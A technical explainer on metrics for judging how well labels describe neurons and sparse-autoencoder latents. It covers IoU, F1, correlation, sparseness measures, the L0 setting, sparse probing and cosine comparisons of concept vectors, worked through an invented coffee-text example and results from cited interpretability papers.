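| Balanced accuracy | average of the hit rate and the share of other texts correctly rejected | 0.94 |
| F1 | 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.46 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.30 |
| Pearson correlation | covariance of the two columns / product of their standard deviations | 0.52 |
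| Cosine similarity | dot product of the two columns / product of their lengths | 0.53 |

The last two rows compare two columns of 10,000 ones and zeros. One column records where unit A fires, and the other records which texts are about coffee.

Unit A scores 0.98 on accuracy but 0.30 on IoU, mainly because of the 9,702 correct rejections. Accuracy gives every text equal weight, so the correct rejections largely determine the score, and a unit that never fires scores 0.99, higher than unit A. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the group of texts with the concept and the group without it, but the 198 false alarms still lower unit A's score by only one percentage point, because they are a small share of the 9,900 texts without the concept. F1 and IoU leave out the correct rejections, so the 198 false alarms lower both scores sharply when there are only 90 hits.

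F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. The cosine between the unit's and the concept's columns of ones and zeros is the geometric mean of precision and hit rate, which for unit A is √(0.3125 × 0.9) = 0.53. Correlation is the cosine after subtracting each column's average. Here the unit rarely fires and the concept is rare, so both averages are close to zero and the correlation nearly equals the cosine.

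Two further scores use every possible threshold. The first is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The AUC equals the probability that a random coffee text activates the unit more than a random other text does, with ties counting as half. The second is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against the hit rate. The four thresholds in the previous section give unit A an AUC of about 0.98 and an AUPRC of about 0.61. A unit with random activations would get about 0.5 and 0.01.

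IoU, F1 and correlation depend on how common the concept is. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, unit A's IoU would be 0.88 if half the texts were about coffee and 0.04 if one in a thousand were. Its correlation would fall from 0.88 to 0.19, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.94. An IoU cut-off that makes sense for one concept may therefore be far too strict for a rarer one.

Correlation can also use the activations themselves, which avoids choosing a threshold. Unit E from the previous section responded very strongly to 10 of the 100 coffee texts and got 0.98 on CCMAS, the score based on average activations. Its correlation with coffee is only 0.30, which means the coffee label accounts for 9% of the variance in its activations.

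### Matching channels to regions of images

The classic use of IoU in this field is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which used it to label the channels of image networks. A channel responds to the same pattern anywhere in an image and produces a coarse map of activations. The paper compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images labelled for objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most of these labels apply to individual pixels.

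"Network Dissection" set a threshold for each channel that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceeded, counting every location in every image. It then enlarged each activation map to the size of its image and marked the pixels above the threshold. For each concept, it calculated the intersection over union (IoU) by dividing the number of pixels in the whole data set that were both marked and labelled with the concept by the number that were either. A channel counted as a detector if its highest IoU for any concept was above 0.04.

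An IoU of 0.04 is a low cut-off. If the marked and labelled regions have the same total area, it means that less than 8% of each region overlaps the other. But the fixed activation threshold also makes high scores impossible for common concepts. If a channel marks 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 10% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05, even if every marked pixel is correct. Bau and colleagues used the cut-off mainly to compare networks, and found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

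They also checked the labels with human raters, who looked at the image patches that most activated each channel. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the raters accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, because Broden had too few words for the simple colours and textures that those channels detect. Raters who see only the strongest activations cannot notice a channel's weaker responses to other things. The 0.5% threshold excludes those responses too, which helps explain the "bus detector" labels that Gale and colleagues disputed.

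Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual channels are more interpretable than random directions. They applied a random rotation to the activation vectors of the same AlexNet layer, in a version trained to recognise places, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all 256 channels. The next layer can reverse the rotation, so no information was lost and the network could classify images exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and by less when the rotation was smaller.

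This is good evidence that channels are easier to interpret than random directions, but it doesn't show that they are the easiest directions to interpret. Using a different measure, Klindt and colleagues found directions in another network that were easier to interpret than its neurons.

### Labels made of several concepts

A one-word label may fit a unit badly because the unit responds to a combination of concepts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by joining labels with AND, OR and NOT. For one unit, the best short formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The search starts with single labels, adds one label at a time and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step.

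"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" used logical formulas of concept labels to describe 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes. The average intersection over union (IoU) rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten labels raised this to 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, including tennis courts and baseball fields but not football fields.

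Some of this improvement is automatic, because the best longer formula always scores at least as well as the best shorter one on the same data, and searching through more formulas gives more chances to fit noise. Scoring the final formula on new images would show how much of the improvement carries over.

A formula with a high score can also be hard to interpret. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. The images for another unit, whose formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all contain vertical rails, but this isn't obvious from the formula alone. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search combined labels for objects that have them.

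Mu and Andreas ran the same search on a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One unit's formula had an IoU of 0.586, but they could not say what the unit did. The formula was true of any pair whose first sentence contained a noun and whose second did not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which describes a great many pairs. Sets that each cover a large share of the inputs overlap a lot by chance. If two unrelated sets each cover a share p of the inputs, their expected IoU is about p / (2 − p), which is 0.59 when p is 0.74 but only 0.005 when p is 0.01.

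Later papers changed the search but kept IoU. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) calculates IoU separately for different ranges of a unit's activation, so the formulas also cover weaker activations. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) breaks IoU into smaller quantities to analyse what determines the match.

### Two tests for the scores themselves

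Researchers have used many scores to evaluate labels, often without justifying the choice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 of them. The paper starts with an imaginary unit that fires only on pets. The unit fires on the first three of these six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Precision | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
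| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision gives the correct label, "pet", the same score as "animal", which is too general, and the hit rate gives it the same score as "dog" and "cat", which are too specific. Only IoU scores "pet" higher than all the other labels.

In the original paper, Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names of precision and recall (the usual term for the hit rate) because they treat the concept as a predictor of the unit's firing, instead of the reverse. Their "recall" is the precision in this table, and their "precision" is the hit rate. The swap also affects balanced accuracy, AUC and AUPRC, whose usual versions they call "inverse". For example, unit A's balanced accuracy of 0.94 is their "inverse balanced accuracy", and their plain "balanced accuracy" for unit A would be 0.66. The results below use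 the usual names.

The pets example leads to two tests for scores. Each test takes a label that fits a unit well and makes it fit worse, so a sound score should fall.

- The missing-labels test removes each positive label with a probability of one half. The result is like describing a pet unit as a dog unit.
- The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many. The result is like describing a pet unit as an animal unit.

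Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 100 coffee texts among our 10,000. Every score in this table is 1 before we change the labels. The tests would then give the following rounded averages.

| Score | Half of the labels removed | Number of labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hit rate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
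| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy barely changes in either test, because 50 or 100 wrong labels are only 0.5% or 1% of 10,000 texts. Balanced accuracy barely changes when half of the labels disappear, because the 50 resulting false alarms are about 0.5% of the 9,950 texts without a label. For a concept in one text per thousand, both changes would be about ten times smaller, but IoU would still fall to 0.5.

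Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests in eight settings, using simulated perfect units and real units from image and language networks. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every test. The five that passed were correlation, cosine, F1, IoU and a version of AUPRC that treats the unit's firing as the thing to predict. The usual version of AUPRC passed on real units but failed on simulated units that fired on half the inputs.

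The hit rate, balanced accuracy, AUC and the difference between average activations all failed the missing-labels test, so they can favour labels that are too specific. Precision failed the extra-labels test. Accuracy failed both tests, as did Spearman correlation, which uses the activations' rank order instead of their values. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of these failures to rare concepts. When a concept occurred in more than 10% of inputs, every score except precision passed the extra-labels test on simulated units.

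Random changes to labels only crudely imitate human mistakes, so the researchers also tested real categories that were too broad or too narrow. The same scores did well. A more serious limitation is that nobody knows the true function of the hidden units in two of the eight settings. For these units, the researchers treated the label with the highest IoU as correct, which gives IoU an advantage. The simulations do not have this problem.

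They also compared the scoring methods on units whose function they knew, most of them in a network's final layer, where training assigns each unit a category or a word. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored highest. A perfect method would get 1, and random guessing would get about 0.

| Score | Average result |
|---|---|
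| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine | 0.867 |
| AUPRC (firing as the thing to predict) | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.809 |
| Hit rate | 0.804 |
| AUC | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 |
| Precision | 0.672 |

Correlation and cosine probably did better than IoU because they use the full range of activations and don't need a threshold. The gap between IoU and balanced accuracy is tiny, even though only IoU passed both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may behave differently from final-layer units.

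They describe passing the two tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good score. Cosine similarity passed both tests and came second in the comparison, but it depends on a unit's average activation. Adding 1 to every activation of a set of concept units cut cosine similarity's result in the known-function comparison from 0.90 to 0.04, while correlation stayed at 0.89. The network would work the same way after such a shift if the next layer subtracted the constant.

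Adding a constant to a unit's activations can change its cosine with a concept's labels. If unit A's activation were 2 when it fires and 1 when it does not, instead of 1 and 0, its cosine with the coffee labels would fall from 0.53 to 0.18. Its cosine with a label that applies to every text, such as "contains words", would rise from 0.17 to 0.99. Its correlation with the coffee labels would still be 0.52, because correlation subtracts the averages first. Correlation is therefore the safer default, ideally reported alongside the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

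### Ratings based on more than the strongest activations

Researchers who ask people to judge a label usually show them only the inputs that activate the unit most. This tests precision but not the hit rate, so a label as general as "animal" would get a perfect score for the pet unit.

Adding some random inputs does not fix this. OpenAI's project to explain GPT-2's neurons scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random text. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a similar mixture of 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. Correlation failed the extra-labels test on this sample, although it had passed on all the data. For the perfect coffee unit, the test adds 100 wrong labels among 9,900 texts. A random sample of 25 of those texts would contain none of the wrong labels about 78% of the time, and in those cases the score would not change.

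Labelling all the data is expensive. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a follow-up study by Oikarinen, Yan and two colleagues, labelling 50,000 images for one pairing of a unit and a description would cost about $600. The study cut costs by showing raters more of the images likely to affect the correlation, mainly those that strongly activate the unit and seem to contain the concept. SigLIP, an automatic image-labelling model, made the initial guess about whether an image contained the concept. To correct for the uneven sampling, the calculation gives an image with ten times the usual chance of selection a tenth of the usual weight.

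Rater errors can greatly lower even a perfect unit's score when a concept is rare. The raters were wrong about 23% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a concept, such a rater would correctly mark 77 of them but would also wrongly mark about 2,277 others. A unit that fired on exactly the 100 images containing the concept would have a correlation of only 0.13 with those labels. A majority vote among three such raters would still wrongly mark about 1,330 images and correctly mark 87.

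The study therefore used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept was really present. If the concept occurs in 5% of images and all three raters say it is present, the probability is 66%. If only two do, it is 15%, though a majority vote would count the concept as present. Together, the sampling and Bayes' rule cut the cost about 40-fold, and the researchers could evaluate 1,000 pairings for $2,160.

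The researchers compared five methods of describing units, using 100 units from each of two image networks. The best method's descriptions had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the units' activations. Noisy ratings may account for part of this, but when SigLIP supplied the labels instead, the best method still reached only 0.24 and 0.30 on the two networks. Methods that used large language models to write descriptions did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this to overly specific descriptions, which result from using only the strongest activations.

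The best method, Linear Explanations, fits the whole range of activations. It can also describe a unit as a weighted sum, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", though the human study allowed only one concept per unit. An earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), used SigLIP to compare longer descriptions on one of the two networks. Weighted sums averaged a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.14 for logical formulas like those of Mu and Andreas. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the formulas used Broden's labels, which lack many of the animal species this network had learned to recognise.

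### High scores for the wrong label

A label with a high correlation or IoU may still be slightly or completely wrong, partly because concepts occur together. Suppose that 95 texts mention both coffee and cafés, five mention only coffee and five mention only cafés. A unit that detects cafés perfectly has an IoU of 95/105, or 0.90, with coffee. Only 10 of the 10,000 texts distinguish the two labels, and a small sample might include none of them.

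The correct label may also be missing from the list of candidates. "Bullring" scored highest for the sports-field unit because nothing on the list meant "sports field". This problem may be worse in larger networks. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes how a small language model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A researcher who tested only "capital letters" would find a low hit rate for each of these neurons and might overlook all three.

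The choice of data matters too. Oikarinen and colleagues cite an earlier study of the language model BERT in which neurons seemed to have a clear meaning on one collection of text and a completely different one on another. They suggest looking only at the strongest activations contributed to this illusion, and they recommend checking a label on more than one data set.

Finally, the labels can be poor. Some researchers use an image generator to make pictures of a concept and treat every other image in the data set as a negative example, although some of those images also contain the concept. This creates the same error that the missing-labels test introduces deliberately, and it can halve the IoU of a perfect unit. Balanced accuracy and AUC have an advantage here because missing labels barely affect them.

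Bad labels can also make a unit look better than it is. If a researcher labels a text as being about coffee whenever it contains the word "coffee", a unit that detects only that word gets a perfect score on every measure in this section. The unit would not fire on "She ordered a flat white", but this would not count as a miss because the sentence would not be labelled as being about coffee.

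## Counting the units that are active for a concept

The measures so far apply to one unit at a time. A researcher can instead take one text and count the units that fire on it. This count is usually called L0, after the mathematical notation for the number of non-zero entries in a list. The L0 of an SAE usually means the average number of latents that fire on a token.

A concept covers many texts, so the researcher has to combine their counts somehow. Here are the units that fire on four invented coffee texts:

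| Coffee text | Units that fire | Active count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q, R | 3 |
| 2 | P, Q, S, T | 4 |
| 3 | P, U | 2 |
| 4 | Q, V, W | 3 |

An average of 3 units fire per text. Eight units fire on at least one text (the union), and no unit fires on all four (the intersection). A researcher could report 3, 8 or 0 as "the number of units active for coffee".

The average count equals the sum of the units' hit rates, here ¾ each for P and Q and ¼ each for the other six. Adding texts can only enlarge the union and shrink the intersection, or leave them unchanged. Without the fourth text, the union would contain 6 units and the intersection 1. Suppose instead that each of 10,000 latents fires on a random 1% of coffee texts. The average count is about 100 for any number of texts, but over 100 texts the union contains about 6,300 latents and the intersection is almost certainly empty.

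Unit A from the running example fires on 90 of the 100 coffee texts, so it is not in their intersection. If we picked 10 of those texts at random, it would fire on all 10 only about a third of the time. A latent that fires on every text, on any topic, is always in the intersection. It would be more useful to count the units whose hit rate for coffee is above a stated level, such as 70%, and whose false-alarm rate is below a second stated level.

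The same choice arises within a single text, because an SAE gives a set of active latents for each token. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, take the union over tokens and call it the input's signature. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) pools the latents active anywhere in a collection of parsed sentences. Pooling is a sensible way to discard latents that never fire, but the resulting number describes the collection rather than a typical word in it.

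Intersections over tokens have the opposite problem. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that 5–11% of a typical latent's runs of activity were followed by a single inactive token before the latent fired again. Many SAEs set weak activations to zero, so a latent that is barely active can drop out for one token and be excluded from the intersection.

### Measures that need no threshold

A count treats a barely active unit the same as a strongly active one. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), about 21 latents were active on average in activation vectors that the SAE reconstructed well. But the strongest latent supplied about 49% of the total activation, and the second strongest only about 10%.

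Counting active neurons is harder still, because in many modern language models their activations are rarely exactly zero. *Sparsing Law* (2024) compares several rules for deciding which neurons to ignore. One applies the same cut-off to every layer. Another keeps the k strongest neurons in each layer, so the count per layer is k for every input and can't be used to compare concepts.

Three other measures use the activations themselves. For n activations r₁ to rₙ, none of them negative, the formulas are:

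- Treves–Rolls sparseness = (Σr / n)² / (Σr² / n)
- Participation ratio = (Σr)² / Σr²
- Gini coefficient = 1 − 2 · Σ (r₍ₖ₎ / Σr) · (n − k + ½) / n, where r₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest activation

If four of ten units have activations of 6, 2, 1 and 1 and the rest are at zero, the activations add up to 10 and their squares to 42. Treves–Rolls sparseness is then 1² / 4.2 ≈ 0.24, and the participation ratio is 100 / 42 ≈ 2.4. Only the four active units contribute to the Gini sum, which is 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.12. The Gini coefficient is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.76.

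| Activations | Active count (threshold 0) | Treves–Rolls | Participation ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 and six zeros | 4 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 0.76 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 and six values of 0.01 | 10 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 four times and six zeros | 4 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.60 |

Adding a little noise raises the active count from 4 to 10 but barely changes the other measures. The participation ratio is the easiest to interpret because it gives an effective number of units. It is 4 when four units are equally active and 2.4 when one of the four dominates.

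Treves–Rolls sparseness is the participation ratio divided by n, so a low value means a sparse response. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* uses this formula, which gives 0.24 for the first row. Some researchers reverse the scale so that a high value means a sparse response. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* subtracts the result from 1, which would give 0.76. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* does the same, then rescales it so that the maximum is 1, which would give 0.85.

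Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested 15 measures against six criteria, four of which come from economists' work on wealth inequality. The "Robin Hood" criterion requires sparseness to fall when some activation moves from a strong unit to a weaker one. L0, the count of active units, fails this criterion because it doesn't change when activation moves between two units that both stay active. Only the Gini coefficient met all six. Treves–Rolls sparseness was not among the 15, but it also meets all six when reversed so that higher values mean sparser activity.

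For an SAE with thousands of latents, the participation ratio is still more practical. If the layer in the first row had 990 more silent units, its participation ratio would still be 2.4, but Treves–Rolls sparseness would fall to 0.002 and the Gini coefficient would rise to 0.998. Almost every text would score close to 0 on the first of these two measures and close to 1 on the second.

"Participation ratio" has a second common meaning. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies the same formula to the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which describe how much the activations vary along different directions. The result is roughly the number of dimensions along which the activations vary over many inputs. If 64 units always rise and fall together, it is 1. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement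 Learning* (2026) describes networks that all had 64 active units in one layer but had participation ratios from about 11 for expert agents to about 31 for agents that had stopped improving.

### Few units per text or few texts per unit

Neuroscientists distinguish population sparseness, which is high if only a few units respond to each input, from lifetime sparseness, which is high if a unit responds to only a few inputs. The same formulas work for both, but population sparseness uses one row of the activation table and lifetime sparseness uses one column.

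Having few units active on each text does not imply that the units are selective, or vice versa. For example, a network might have 100 units and be tested on 100 texts. If the same five units fire on every text and the rest never fire, only 5% of the units are active on each text, but those five units are not selective at all. If instead every unit fires only on the same five texts, every unit is highly selective, but each of those texts activates the whole layer. The averages cannot distinguish these cases, because both have 500 firings, so the average text activates 5% of the units and the average unit fires on 5% of the texts.

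In brains, too, the share of neurons that respond to one stimulus can differ from the share of stimuli that one neuron responds to. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that only a small fraction of neurons in rats responded vigorously to any given tone, although individual neurons responded to a wide range of frequencies. This was partly because half of the neurons responded to none of the sounds. In monkeys' visual cortex, *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* found that a natural image strongly activated about 0.5% of neurons, considerably fewer than researchers had predicted from the lifetime sparseness of single neurons.

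### What else raises the count

The number of active units shows how widely the response to a text is spread. It does not identify the units, so texts about coffee and texts about constitutional law might each activate 50 latents with none in common. If coffee texts activate more latents than legal texts, the difference may be unrelated to coffee.

When the count is a union over tokens, a higher count may only reflect a longer text. If every token activated a random 50 of 10,000 latents, the union would contain about 490 latents for a 10-token text and about 3,900 for a 100-token text. Real tokens share many latents, so the union grows more slowly, but longer texts still tend to have larger unions.

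Symbols and formatting also add to the count of active latents. Templeton and colleagues found latents for elements of Python syntax, and others that fire at particular positions in a list regardless of what the list contains. A coffee recipe with numbered steps could activate list latents that an essay about coffee would not.

Counts do not simply add up when concepts combine. Bolik and colleagues compared the latents active on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". In tests with up to five adjectives per noun, some latents that were active for the plain noun stopped firing when adjectives were added. This would not happen if the active latents were a list of the shovel's properties, because "yellow" would then add latents without removing any.

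### The active count as a training setting

For SAE latents, the active count largely depends on a choice made before training. A top-k SAE keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the count per token is almost the same for every concept. Other SAEs use a penalty that controls the average count but lets it vary between tokens.

The wrong L0 can also change what the latents represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, made artificial activation vectors from 50 known directions, with an average of 11 active in each vector. They trained SAEs on these vectors with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the directions exactly. At 18, some latents mixed several directions, and at 5, all of them did.

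Suppose coffee and breakfast often occur together, but the SAE can use only one latent on a text that involves both. Adding a little of the breakfast direction to the coffee latent makes its reconstructions more accurate on average. In the experiment, the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE that the researchers built from the true directions, with the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so training for accurate reconstruction favoured the wrong latents.

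Nobody knows the true number of active directions in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of mixing in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Mixing makes the latents' directions more similar to one another, and this similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few latents worked best at about the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

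This is stronger evidence that those SAEs have too low an L0 than that 200 is correct. In one model, the similarity stayed low over a wide range of settings. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single correct value. In any case, an SAE with an L0 of 50 and one with an L0 of 200 would give different counts for coffee in the same layer, and they might also have different kinds of latents.

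### How few neurons a classifier needs

Sparse probing measures how few units are enough to detect a concept, rather than how many respond to it. The two numbers can be very different. For example, 200 neurons might respond to coffee even though one of them is enough to detect it.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers that could use at most k neurons. Trying every combination is usually impractical, since 10,000 neurons contain about 167 billion sets of three, so they first selected the neurons whose average activations differed most between texts with and without the concept. For small k, they used an algorithm that finds the best set among these. For larger k, they repeatedly retrained the classifier and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights. They tested over 100 concepts in seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9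 billion parameters, and scored the classifiers by F1 on new data.

Some concepts, such as French text and the programming language Go, needed only one neuron. Others were spread across several. For example, several neurons responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three of them separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else tested. Larger models needed fewer neurons on average, especially for programming languages and facts about people, but the number hardly changed for parts of speech.

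Needing several neurons to classify a concept does not prove superposition, because the concept may have several parts. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's sport, their gender and whether they are alive, so a classifier for living female footballers would need all three. A classifier for athletes in general might need a different neuron for each sport. Researchers can check for this second case by testing whether only one of the neurons fires for each person, but the test does not help with the footballers, because their three neurons fire together.

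Even if a classifier needs only one neuron to detect a concept, other neurons may carry the same information, because adding redundant neurons would not improve the classifier. The score also depends on the choice of contrast texts. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but less than half of its activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen contrast tokens to lower the score much.

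Later studies have applied sparse probing to SAE latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared these classifiers with ordinary ones on 113 data sets, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. For each data set, they picked the method that did best on validation data, which was an SAE classifier in only 14 cases. The average test score was slightly lower than when they chose only among ordinary classifiers. SAEs gave no consistent advantage with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data either. SAEs with a higher L0 did better, which fits the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

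Using more latents can also make a classifier less faithful to the concept. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. The eight latents whose averages differed most included one for living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. When they changed the language of the test sentences, the classifier that used only the living-room latent had an AUC 0.024 higher than the one that used all eight.

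Researchers now use sparse probing mainly to compare SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that one version was the most reliable of the measures tested, though it separated variants of the same SAE design poorly. Results also depend on which tasks are used. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that beat existing SAEs on one set of sparse-probing tasks but was only marginally better on the 113 data sets.

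### When no unit fires on every example

In the table of four coffee texts, no unit fires on all four, but at least one of P and Q fires on each. If neither fires on texts about other topics, a classifier that adds their activations can detect every coffee text, so an empty intersection does not show that the layer lacks the concept.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make the intersection a more informative test. They take the latents that fire on every example of a concept and find all the inputs on which those latents fire together. If those inputs are only coffee texts, the latents jointly pick out coffee. If they also include all the tea texts, the latents pick out something broader. Zhang and colleagues stress that the SAE may still contain information about a concept even when no latent fires on every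 example of it.

The result of this test depends on L0. The researchers tried two types of SAE on artificial data with overlapping concepts. At an L0 of about 2, 59% of concepts in one type and 76% in the other had exactly the same set of returned inputs as another concept. At an L0 of about 64, roughly three quarters of the sets contained no other complete concept.

Several broad latents together can also pick out a narrow concept. In a common type of SAE, a latent fires for every activation vector on one side of a flat boundary, and several such boundaries can enclose a small region. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, the best single latent had an F1 of 0.446. Requiring five latents to fire together raised the F1 to 0.768.

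Zhang and colleagues then tested 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on tokens that begin with a particular letter. They required a latent to fire on at least 70% of the examples instead of all of them, and chose the one that met this requirement while firing on the fewest tokens overall. The chosen latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. For "b", it also fired on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox". Many of these latents seemed to respond to a letter near the start of a token, not only to the first letter.

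Some concepts are too rare to have their own latent. Templeton and colleagues found latents in their largest SAE for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs. They also searched for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they took the five latents that fired most strongly on its name, had Claude describe them, and asked a person whether any description specifically indicated the concept.

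Common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones did not. The chance of finding one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fired. For the largest SAE, which had about 12 million such latents, that is slightly less than once in 12 million words. By this estimate, representing a concept that appears once in a billion words would take an SAE with about a billion such latents. The SAE's training data closely resembled Claude's own, so it is unclear which dataset's concept frequencies determined the pattern.

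A concept without its own latent can still be represented by a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of one latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State. Together they would specify New York City, but a search for a latent specific to the city would find nothing.

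## Cosine similarity of mean activation vectors

A researcher can test whether texts about coffee and tea activate a layer in similar ways by averaging the layer's activation vectors over the texts on each topic and calculating the cosine similarity of the two averages. A count of active units doesn't measure this similarity. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

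### What to subtract before taking the cosine

The table in the first section lists four units' activations on four texts: (3.1, 0, 0.2, 1.2) and (2.6, 0.9, 0, 0) on the two coffee texts, (1.4, 0.7, 0, 0) on the tea text and (0, 0, 2.2, 0) on the court text. The cosine between coffee and tea depends on what the researcher subtracts from each topic's average.

| Subtracted | Coffee vector | Tea vector | Cosine |
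|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2.85, 0.45, 0.10, 0.60) | (1.40, 0.70, 0, 0) | 0.93 |
| Average of the three topic means | (1.43, 0.07, −0.67, 0.40) | (−0.02, 0.32, −0.77, −0.20) | 0.31 |
| Average of all texts on other topics | (2.15, 0.10, −1.00, 0.60) | (−0.50, 0.40, −0.80, −0.40) | −0.18 |
| The court text | (2.85, 0.45, −2.10, 0.60) | (1.40, 0.70, −2.20, 0) | 0.91 |

The first row compares raw means, which include whatever all texts have in common. The second compares centred means. The last two rows compare difference-in-means directions, each calculated as the mean over texts with the concept minus the mean over a contrast set.

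In the third row, tea's contrast set includes the coffee texts and coffee's includes the tea text, which lowers the cosine. In the fourth, the same court text is subtracted from both vectors, which raises it. If the mean vectors of three topics were equally far from one another, subtracting one from the other two would always give a cosine of 0.5. A cosine between two concept vectors therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the baseline.

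Emotion vectors are a recent example of this method. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, applied the procedure to six versions of Google's Gemma 2, using 1,200 short stories per emotion. It has three steps:

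1. Average the activation vectors in each emotion's stories, from the 50th token onwards.
2. Subtract the average over all the emotions.
3. Remove the directions that account for half of the variance in 500 emotionally neutral dialogues.

The third step is another kind of baseline. Hollowell suggests that the removed directions mostly reflect word frequency, text length and formatting, but did not test this. Researchers build "persona vectors" in a similar way, by comparing responses that show a trait such as flattery with responses that lack it.

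### Encoding an average and averaging encodings

If the units are SAE latents, the researcher also has to choose whether to run the SAE on every token and average the latent activations, or to average the model's activation vectors first and run the SAE once on the mean. The two methods can give different results because an SAE sets negative values to zero.

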